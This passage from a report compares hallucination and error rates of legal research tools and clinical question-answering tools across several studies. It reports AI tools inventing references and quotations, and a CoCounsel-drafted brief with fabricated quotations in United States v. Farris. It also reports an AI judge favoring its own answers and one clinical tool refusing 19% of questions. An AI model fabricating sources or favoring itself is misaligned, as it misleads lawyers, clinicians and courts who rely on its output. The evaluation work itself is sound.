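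By August 2024 Dahn was arguing more about how serious the errors were than about how many there were. Dahn predicted that it would be "quite some time" before answers were error-free, and objected to using a single percentage in which a wrong footnote in a correct answer counts the same as an entirely wrong answer. This is a reasonable criticism of the Stanford headline rates. Dahn also conceded that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors, which is very different from what some of the marketing implied.

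### The Vals AI study

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT with web search and three products from smaller legal AI companies: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers and sources. Vals AI later discarded one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

The company collected responses in the first three weeks of July 2025. Each question specified where to look, for example in California primary law, and nobody asked follow-up questions. For the study's lawyer baseline, lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tools except generative AI. They took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

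Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses blind, with names and identifying links removed. At least two graders scored each response on three scales:

- Accuracy, from 0 to 3 points, made up 50% of the overall score.
- Authoritativeness, the quality of the cited sources, also ran from 0 to 3 and made up 40%.
- Appropriateness, meaning clarity and readiness to share, ran from 0 to 2 and made up 10%.

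By mid-2025, ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate on these questions as tools built for lawyers. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the legal products scored 78% to 81%, and the lawyers scored 71%. Overall scores were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers.

The legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on the authoritativeness of their sources, averaging 76% to its 70%. Vals AI attributes the difference to proprietary databases, which is plausible, but the study did not test this by running the same product with different document collections. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, where a web search can find material that a closed database lacks.

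The lawyers' score reflects what one group wrote under test conditions, and it probably understates the quality of the work a firm would send to a client. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave a short answer with little about the exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. Overall, though, the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks they lost marks for brevity. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", they recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took it for a real estate question. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that these lawyers apparently had neither a strong incentive to keep researching nor a supervisor to send weak answers back.

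Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction than on single-jurisdiction questions, and only ChatGPT showed no drop. The size of the drop is quite uncertain because this finding rests on just 14 questions. One of them asked for a survey of all 50 states, and Counsel Stack timed out without responding. A zero on a question where a tool would normally score 75% lowers its average over 14 questions by more than five points.

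### Who stayed out

The Vals study did not include the legal research tools that most lawyers use. Spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that neither company had opted in, and gave no reason. vLex agreed to enter its assistant, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Harvey, a prominent legal AI company, was also absent. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that legal research had only recently become relevant to Harvey, after it began working with LexisNexis in June 2025.

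Some of these companies had been more willing to have their tools tested on other tasks. In February 2025 Vals AI published results for CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey and Oliver on seven other legal tasks, such as summarizing documents. Lexis+ AI was originally part of that study too. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, LexisNexis withdrew it from every task except legal research, which Vals AI then moved into the separate study that LexisNexis did not join.

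Vals AI lets every company withdraw its product before publication. This rule probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it biases the published scores upward if companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw. For example, if six tools scored 60%, 65%, 70%, 78%, 80% and 81%, and the makers of the three weakest withdrew, the published average would be about 80%, compared with 72% for all six.

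Whether this happened in 2025 is unknown. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one major company took part but kept its results private, though a company may have other reasons to do that. A market leader has more to lose from a narrow defeat, and some companies complain that scores are out of date by the time they appear. The safest reading is that the 78% to 81% range describes the products that stayed in and is weak evidence about Westlaw or Lexis. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer, although blind grading limits how much this could bias the scores.

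### Why the two sets of scores cannot be subtracted

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the Stanford questions in 2024, and the Vals products scored about 80% for accuracy in 2025. The 15-point difference does not measure progress, partly because the Stanford figure is the share of answers that passed, while the Vals figure is an average of marks that include partial credit.

The same average accuracy on the Vals scale can result from very different numbers of flawed answers. Among 100 answers averaging 80%, 20 are flawed if every flawed answer scored 0 out of 3, but 60 are flawed if every flawed answer scored 2 out of 3. Reporting that average as a 20% error rate would therefore be a mistake.

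The graders also penalized different faults. The Vals graders took marks off for omissions, which the Stanford graders did not. The Vals graders scored bad citations separately, and they could give 2 out of 3 to an answer that would have failed the Stanford test because of a minor error. When ChatGPT could not find a document, it sometimes earned partial credit for answering from general knowledge.

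The questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues included false premises and sought out areas where the law varies or had recently changed. Vals AI used typical questions from practice and told the products which body of law to search, which gave them one less chance to choose a source that didn't apply. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the Vals study, told Artificial Lawyer that it did not cover research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

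No product appeared in both tests. The closest match is GPT-4 without documents and ChatGPT with web search, but they are very different systems. Legal AI very likely improved between 2024 and 2025, and Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI believes the underlying models improved quickly. Measuring the improvement would require asking successive versions of one product the same questions and grading the answers by the same rules. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their dataset so that future tests could use questions the models had not seen.

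### Tests of the current products

A general web search on December 6, 2026 found no independent 2026 test of CoCounsel Legal, Lexis+ with Protégé, Harvey or Vincent AI. The search did not cover preprint servers or news archives, so one may exist.

In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes Thomson Reuters' evaluation of CoCounsel Legal, in which experienced attorneys reviewed its work on 50 complex tasks from the CoCoBench benchmark. Complex tasks may well reflect legal work better than single questions do. But Thomson Reuters owns both the product and the benchmark, and Magesh and colleagues warn that tests run by sellers of facial recognition and hiring software have missed serious problems.

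Law firms also run private trials but rarely publish the numbers. Paul Weiss tested Harvey for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work that the firm found any efficiency gain difficult to measure.

In LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer reviewing the Stanford study advises caution with its 2024 rates because LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released the current CoCounsel that August. The reviewer also cites *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The case shows that the newer product can still contribute to errors in court, but one brief is not enough to measure how often it does.

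## Error rates measured in clinical question-answering tools

Tests of commercial medical assistants have mostly measured answer quality or potential harm rather than hallucination. Two studies from June 2026 ranked the quality of answers from OpenEvidence and general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, and reached opposite results. Neither provides a hallucination rate comparable to the Stanford figures for legal tools. A third study, NOHARM, measured how often the advice was potentially harmful. The only hallucination rate comes from an experiment on a German cancer guideline, which tested research systems rather than the products doctors use.

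### The NYU Langone study

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They compared two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The general-purpose models could use search tools, so they too had access to outside sources.

The first stage used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and a panel of AI models graded the answers against criteria based on physicians' opinions. The third used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US clinicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness,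 completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. This stage also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary search results.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
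| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The MedQA and HealthBench scores are from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The clinicians' grades are from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which also contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies.

All 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its overall score is a simple average of the four scales, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general-purpose models' overall scores. Poor presentation therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. UpToDate Expert AI, which answers from its own articles, refused 19% of the questions, while the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. Ask Practical Law AI, which also searches a small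 edited library, behaved similarly in the Stanford test.

The clinicians could also flag an answer as containing a hallucination. The number of flags did not differ significantly between systems (Cochran's Q = 5.00, P = 0.42), and flags were probably very rare. In their written comments on low-scoring answers, the clinicians mentioned a hallucination or unsupported claim four times, twice for OpenEvidence and once each for GPT-5.2 and UpToDate. If the test used one verdict per answer, four flags divided this way among four different questions would produce a Q of exactly 5.00, as would a single flag. Either number would be less than 1% of the 600 answers. But this rate would include only hallucinations that clinicians noticed while reading. The researchers did not assess citation quality, and clinicians could easily have failed to flag an answer that cited a real source for a claim it does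 not support.

### The reviewers' objections

The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only judge, with no grading by clinicians. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created the HealthBench benchmark, supplied the judge and built the top-scoring model. The researchers responded by adding a clinician-graded stage. They also replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models being compared with the clinical tools. The reviewer called this an improvement but complained, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers then agreed to present the clinicians' grades as their main evidence and the HealthBench results as supplementary.

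The HealthBench percentages depend heavily on the judge. OpenEvidence scored 74.3% in the first version of the paper and 62.6% in the published one, and UpToDate fell from 75.2% to 61.3%. The researchers had collected the tools' answers in autumn 2025 and apparently reused them, so the change in grading alone seems to have lowered each tool's score by 12 to 14 points.

Reusing the old answers also put the clinical tools at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran newer general-purpose models in February 2026. In the first version, which compared systems from the same period, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on the exam questions, which was not significantly different from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91.4%. The third stage avoids this problem because the researchers queried the clinical tools again in February.

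Reviewers also worried that the general-purpose models had seen the answers to MedQA and HealthBench during training, since both sets are public. The researchers conceded that this was possible and pointed to the NYU queries, which nobody had published. This is a good response to the concern about contamination, but clinicians had addressed those questions to a version of GPT and may have chosen questions that suit it.

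Another objection was that the researchers queried the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software, but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand because the companies offered no public API. Hidden instructions or length limits on the websites could have affected the answers. A reviewer proposed matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined, arguing that doctors receive the format along with the content. Their decision makes sense for a test of products, but it makes the scores less informative about medical knowledge.

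In response to the second round of review, the researchers sorted 101 optional comments on low-scoring answers by type of failure, sometimes assigning more than one label to a comment. Incomplete clinical content came up 55 times and the omission of safety-critical information 33 times, compared with 20 factual errors and the four hallucinations. OpenEvidence's answers received 52 of the 153 labels, including 13 of the 18 for disorganization. Because commenting was optional, these counts reflect what graders chose to criticize and do not measure error rates.

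OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company alleged the NYU authors had asked for API access to build a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. The first version of the study disclosed that Oermann had consulted for Google, whose model later ranked first in the clinicians' grading.

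### The study OpenEvidence asked for

OpenEvidence also approached another group of researchers for a new test three days after the NYU paper came out, and they released a preprint less than two weeks later, according to the STAT News report *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026).

The preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset called Real-POCQi, which contains 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the respondents. No author is affiliated with the company. Jean Feng, the lead author, analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, and the team has published the questions, answers and ratings.

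The company emailed 12,000 US physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Slightly more than half had OpenEvidence accounts. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with side-by-side answers from two tools picked at random from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They judged which answer was better, or whether the two were equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. In the main analysis, they saw only the text, without citations.

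The researchers summarized the choices as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points on accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. It also led on the other four measures. Its lead was largest on source quality, where its win difference was 38.8 points.

In direct comparisons, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and the two equal the remaining 40% or so. These numbers do not measure how often any system was wrong, since two answers rated equal might both be right or share the same mistake. The source-quality result is odd because physicians in the main analysis judged sources without seeing the citations. They could rely only on references in the text itself, such as a mention of a professional society's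 guideline.

Feng and colleagues tested several explanations for OpenEvidence's lead. Physicians without OpenEvidence accounts also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders. Longer answers tended to win, but OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter. When the researchers counted only strong preferences, its lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points. These results make it less likely that a simple bias toward a familiar product or a long answer explains the lead, but they cannot show whether the few physicians who responded were typical.

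### Why the two studies disagree

NYU's study drew its real-world questions from people using GPT, and Feng's drew them from people using OpenEvidence. Clinicians probably send different questions to each tool, and OpenEvidence has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians asked short questions and that the questions in Feng's study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions in Feng's preprint, where none is longer than one sentence and one reads "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

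The source of the questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, a panel of AI judges placed OpenEvidence more than 14 points behind every general-purpose model on HealthBench prompts. When physicians in Feng's study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five measures, leading by 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies used different samples of HealthBench, but the shared source suggests that the graders or the product versions mattered a great deal.

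Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to repeat the physicians' comparisons. The AI judges usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Combining the three judges did not help, as the average correlation between their rankings and the physicians' was about zero (−0.067). This is a reason to give less weight to NYU's HealthBench stage, which relied on a similar panel.

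It does not explain the NYU clinicians' grades. Those clinicians scored each answer separately against written criteria and were not matched to questions by specialty, while Feng's clinicians compared two answers in their own field. NYU kept each product's formatting, but Feng and colleagues showed all answers in the same format, which would have removed some of the faults that lowered OpenEvidence's clarity grades. They also used OpenEvidence through an API and tested a version from June, four months newer than NYU's.

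Graders in both studies often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance. NYU's clinicians had an alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20, though their scores rarely differed by more than one point. Feng's physicians had a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the measures and 0.09 on verifiability. Averages over many answers can still be meaningful when graders are this inconsistent, but a single grade is weak evidence of whether an answer was right.

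The NYU queries are the more independent test, while Real-POCQi is larger and closer to what OpenEvidence's users ask. Neither shows which kind of tool is more accurate in general. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of tool would learn more by testing both on its own clinicians' questions.

### Harmful advice and omissions

NOHARM measures something closer to an error rate. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study led from Stanford and Harvard, started with 100 cases based on real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. It added ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the recommendations, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

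For each case, the team listed many possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A system commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated its potential harm as severe. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously continuing nivolumab and adding other drugs to limit the reaction, which the specialists considered inappropriate.

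The July 2026 version covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical RAG tools, which Palmer identifies as OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence, but the differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. The results do not include UpToDate Expert AI.

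More than 80% of the severe errors across all systems were omissions, so most of the harm that NOHARM measures would not count as hallucination under the Stanford definition. An answer that recommends the right drug but omits an essential blood test may contain no false statements and cite every source properly. A harmless false statement, such as a wrong publication date for a trial, is a hallucination but would not affect a NOHARM score. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations.

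Software graded the answers by matching them to the list of rated actions. On a sample of 1,410 labels, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.804 versus 0.784). But the researchers acknowledge that the software was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Some omissions also concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a chatbot to cover. The percentages are best treated as scores on these cases rather than rates of harm to patients, which would depend on what doctors did with the advice.

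The comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute rates, and it favors the clinical tools. Wu and colleagues recorded lower scores by hand than through an API for every product they tested both ways, so NYU's method of access may have led it to understate what OpenEvidence can do. However, the two rounds took place on different dates, so product updates may explain the difference.

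### Smaller studies of OpenEvidence

The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only eleven peer-reviewed evaluations available by January 2026. Eight studied OpenEvidence as the main subject and three used it as a comparator. The reviewers concluded that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on structured questions that a guideline could answer. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources that it had cited accurately. It also tended to reinforce clinicians' existing decisions rather than change them.

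The review gives no overall error rate, and pooling eleven small studies of different specialties would not produce a very meaningful one. OpenEvidence also updates its product continuously, so studies from different months may have tested different systems. Checking whether its references exist requires a different method from testing whether they support its claims.

*Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, based on international guidelines. Its results fit the review's finding about structured questions. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest. Most of the tools missed a question about smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, choosing better-known conditions such as diabetes.

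*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, October 2026) reports 80 ratings of OpenEvidence's answers by clinicians in six countries. About 88% of the ratings called the answer completely or almost entirely accurate. The other 12% is not a hallucination rate, because an "almost entirely" accurate answer may contain errors and several people rated answers to the same ten questions. The raters also wrote the study. They noticed one serious omission: OpenEvidence did not suggest malaria for a child with a fever in Kenya, although the prompt gave the location.

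### An experiment with one guideline

None of these studies isolates the effect of retrieval, because the competing products differ in many other ways. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* by running the same five models with and without access to the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. They wrote 50 questions from the guideline.

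The software split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It searched them by both keywords and embeddings, reranked the results and gave the model the top five. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, then compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It flagged an answer as a hallucination if any claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or contained invented specifics. The reported rate is the share of answers flagged. It is narrower than the Stanford rate because the judge did not consider whether citations supported the claims.

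Retrieval reduced the rate from 42% to 4% across the five models, or from about 106 of 250 answers to 10. The average answer also shrank from 484 words to 264, leaving less text that could contain mistakes. The reduction in the rate remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

The starting figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In an earlier round, three surgeons checked the answers that four of the same models gave to the same questions without retrieval, and flagged far fewer hallucinations.

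| Model | Surgeons, without retrieval | AI judge, without retrieval | AI judge, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.3% | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.3% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5-chat | Not tested | 28% | 4% |

The surgeons also gave a hallucination rate of 7.3% to a custom GPT that had the guideline, which was worse than three of the four models without it. Vollmer and colleagues say that the two sets of rates are not directly comparable and that the judge's figures supersede the surgeons'. But the surgeons' definition of a hallucination was very similar to the judge's, and included invented citations. The same model's rate was 1.3% in one set and 36% in the other, which suggests that the surgeons and the judge applied their definitions very differently.

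In a later round, the surgeons and the AI judge did agree, flagging 16.5% and 18.2% of answers respectively. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the surgeons could usually tell which answers used retrieval. They guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even though the researchers had removed citations to prevent this, and they may have graded the retrieval-based answers more favorably because they expected them to be better. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge could share this bias. They place more trust in measures computed directly from the search logs, such as the share of relevant guideline sections included in the top five passages, which was 92%. However, this measures only the search, and a model can still misread a passage it has received.

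The test's other limit is that it used a single guideline. Every question had an answer in the document, and the software never had to choose between countries, editions or conflicting authorities. This may be why the remaining rate was so much lower than the 17% to 33% in the Stanford test. A second trial, with 20 questions on a guideline about jaw damage from bone-strengthening drugs, produced a similar drop, from 40% to 4%, but it came from the same specialty and used the same judge. The cancer guideline also dates from March 2021, so the judge could flag a correct description of a newer treatment as a hallucination because it contradicted the reference answer, and could pass outdated advice repeated from the guideline.

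## Invented sources and invented quotations

Retrieval is most effective at preventing fabrication, where a tool presents a source, passage or quotation that does not exist. A tool that takes its citations from an index will rarely invent a whole document, but it can still attribute invented words to a real one.

Tests of models without retrieval give a baseline for how often models invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models without web search by asking them to supply a reference that had been removed from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers. The researchers searched four bibliographic indexes for every title and found no match for 55% of the 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. The test was hard because the removed reference in 50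 of the passages was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no suitable paper to find. But even when the models named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only about half the time. When they got the authors wrong, they usually kept the first and invented the rest.

### Where the citation comes from

A retrieval tool can avoid these errors if the model never writes the reference. Each passage in the index has an identifier. The model marks which passage it used, and the software prints the title, authors and link from the stored record. The model may mark the wrong passage, but it cannot cite a document outside the index. Topaz and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the database supplies the full record so that the model doesn't have to complete it.

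Tools that search the open web don't always work this way. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents with web search. They classed a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. Between 3% and 13% of links met that definition, depending on the system. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a page that once existed but was never archived would also count as invented.

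Dead links are easy to fix with a link checker. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could use one to correct their citations, dead links fell to under 1% of each model's total. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

A link checker cannot detect an invented quotation attributed to a real document. A model generates quotations the way it generates any other text, without switching into a copying mode. If the exact passage is in the prompt, the model will usually reproduce it. If the passage is missing, or supports the point less neatly than the answer needs, the model may write a sentence that such a source could plausibly contain. Rao and colleagues did not measure invented quotations, which they treat as a separate problem that needs its own study, and neither did the medical audits below.

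### Audits of medical references

The largest audit of OpenEvidence's references is Lotan, Omar and colleagues' *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026). The researchers gave the tool 150 standardized prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned, about 33 per answer. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

Finding none does not establish a rate of zero. If each reference had an independent chance p of being invented, the chance of finding none would be

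(1 − p)^4979

If the true rate of invented references were about 3/4979, or 0.06%, the chance of finding none would be 5%, so a rate much higher than that is unlikely. References in the same answer are probably not independent, since one fault could affect several of them. Counting answers instead is more cautious, and zero in 150 is compatible with up to about 2% of answers containing an invented reference. OpenEvidence does well on either calculation. But Lotan and colleagues checked only whether the references existed, not whether they supported what OpenEvidence wrote.

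Thirteen medical librarians in Massachusetts compared OpenEvidence with five general-purpose chatbots in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026). They asked each tool for peer-reviewed articles on low-bacteria diets and on a method of checking that patients understand their discharge instructions, then asked for "additional" articles up to three times. Between four and seven librarians tested each tool, and they searched PubMed, the journals and the web for every citation. They still counted a citation as real if it had a wrong date or volume number but they could identify the source.

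| Tool | Invented, of all citations | Invented, of unique citations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (71%) | 125 of 154 (81%) |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63%) | 63 of 88 (72%) |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (42%) | 72 of 99 (73%) |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3%) | 3 of 46 (6.5%) |
| OpenEvidence | 0 | 0 |

The second column is higher because the tools often repeated real articles and seldom repeated invented ones. Ettien and colleagues suggest that OpenEvidence may find citations with the search features of its medical collections instead of having the model generate them, which would explain the zero.

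The journal published this comparison in October 2026, but the librarians collected the data in August and September 2024, using a mix of free and paid versions. The percentages for the chatbots are therefore out of date. The gap between OpenEvidence and ChatGPT is more durable evidence because it fits how differently the tools obtain citations. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a smaller study of questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra, found a similar gap. Reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 were fabricated.

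Web search considerably reduces how often ChatGPT invents sources, but perhaps only while it has search results left to cite. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with web search alongside three AI research tools (Elicit, Consensus and Scite) and PubMed. They asked four questions about cardiac resynchronization therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the heart's contractions. They gave each AI tool four wordings of each question and took up to ten references per response. They checked every reference by hand and could trace all of them. As in the librarians' study, they did not count small errors in a title or author's name if they could find the article.

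They then asked ChatGPT-5 alone for longer lists, each matching the number of studies in a published systematic review of the same question. The lists had 14, 11, 22 and 12 references, 59 in total. Ten (17%) were invented, nine of them in the list of 22, which covered a newer subject. All ten came after the eleventh reference in their list. If ChatGPT-5 returned exactly as many references as requested, only 15 came after that point, and two thirds of them were invented.

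Di Febo and colleagues think the model invents references when a user requests more than the evidence can supply. That can't be quite right for the list of 22, because the human reviewers had found 22 studies on the same question. It seems more likely that ChatGPT-5 ran out of articles it had found and kept adding references. Unlike the shorter requests, the longer ones also excluded reviews and set a cutoff date, and the researchers ran each prompt only once.

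The librarians' data show a similar pattern. On the question about discharge instructions, Copilot's first responses included 30 real citations and no invented ones. After the first request for more, it gave 17 real and 18 invented. Gemini's invented citations rose from three of 19 to 20 of 27 by the third round. Ettien and colleagues describe the tools' rates as generally consistent from round to round. That description fits ChatGPT, whose citations were mostly invented from the start, but not Copilot or Gemini.

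Short reference lists can also contain errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 350 queries about orthopedic guidelines, which produced fewer than eight references each on average. About 7% of the 2,736 references were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 responses had a completely accurate list.

### Invented text in legal answers

None of the legal tests covered here includes a comparable audit. Magesh and colleagues report that the tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, but do not give a separate rate for fabrication. They write that the systems "occasionally" produced text unrelated to the retrieved documents or materially different from them, and they give examples of how this happens.

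Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which covers disputes over whether bankruptcy cancels a particular debt. According to the tool, the paragraph states that the deadlines for these disputes are jurisdictional. A court has no power to hear a case that misses a jurisdictional deadline, so whether a deadline is jurisdictional could decide a client's case. The legal claim is probably wrong too, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines in a related provision are not jurisdictional.

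Magesh and colleagues trace the error to a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved. The model apparently turned one court's outdated view into the text of a national rule, which carries much more authority. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to open Rule 4007 and look for the paragraph, because the rule exists and the citation would have passed a check against an index.

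Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten cited a real order, *Luther v. Locke*, but falsely named him as its author. Judge Brinkema wrote the order. The answer's next sentence undercut the claim about Wilgarten by describing the plaintiff's appeal from a decision by Judge Ellis, who had made an earlier ruling in the dispute. Every document in the answer was real, so LexisNexis could have called the citation "hallucination-free" in its narrow sense.

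Even that narrow guarantee may have had exceptions. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. If the report is accurate, those cases could not yet have existed. The citations may not have had links, in which case LexisNexis's promise would not have covered them.

### *United States v. Farris*

*United States v. Farris* (2026), an opinion by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in a Kentucky criminal case, shows how invented quotations can get from a legal product into court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges and was appealing an increase in his sentence for playing a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed an opening brief and a reply.

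The opening brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after the Thomson Reuters assistant. According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*, the file's metadata also listed CoCounsel as the author. The judges then found that three quotations in Howe's brief did not appear in the sources it cited. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*, all of which are real. The judges looked for the same or similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so it did not appear that Howe had simply cited the wrong case.

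The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It quoted *Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient", and told the court that it had reversed a sentence increase in that case, when it had upheld the increase. The court did vacate an increase in *Anthony*, but over a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing both. These errors all favored Farris, perhaps because the software was drafting for his side.

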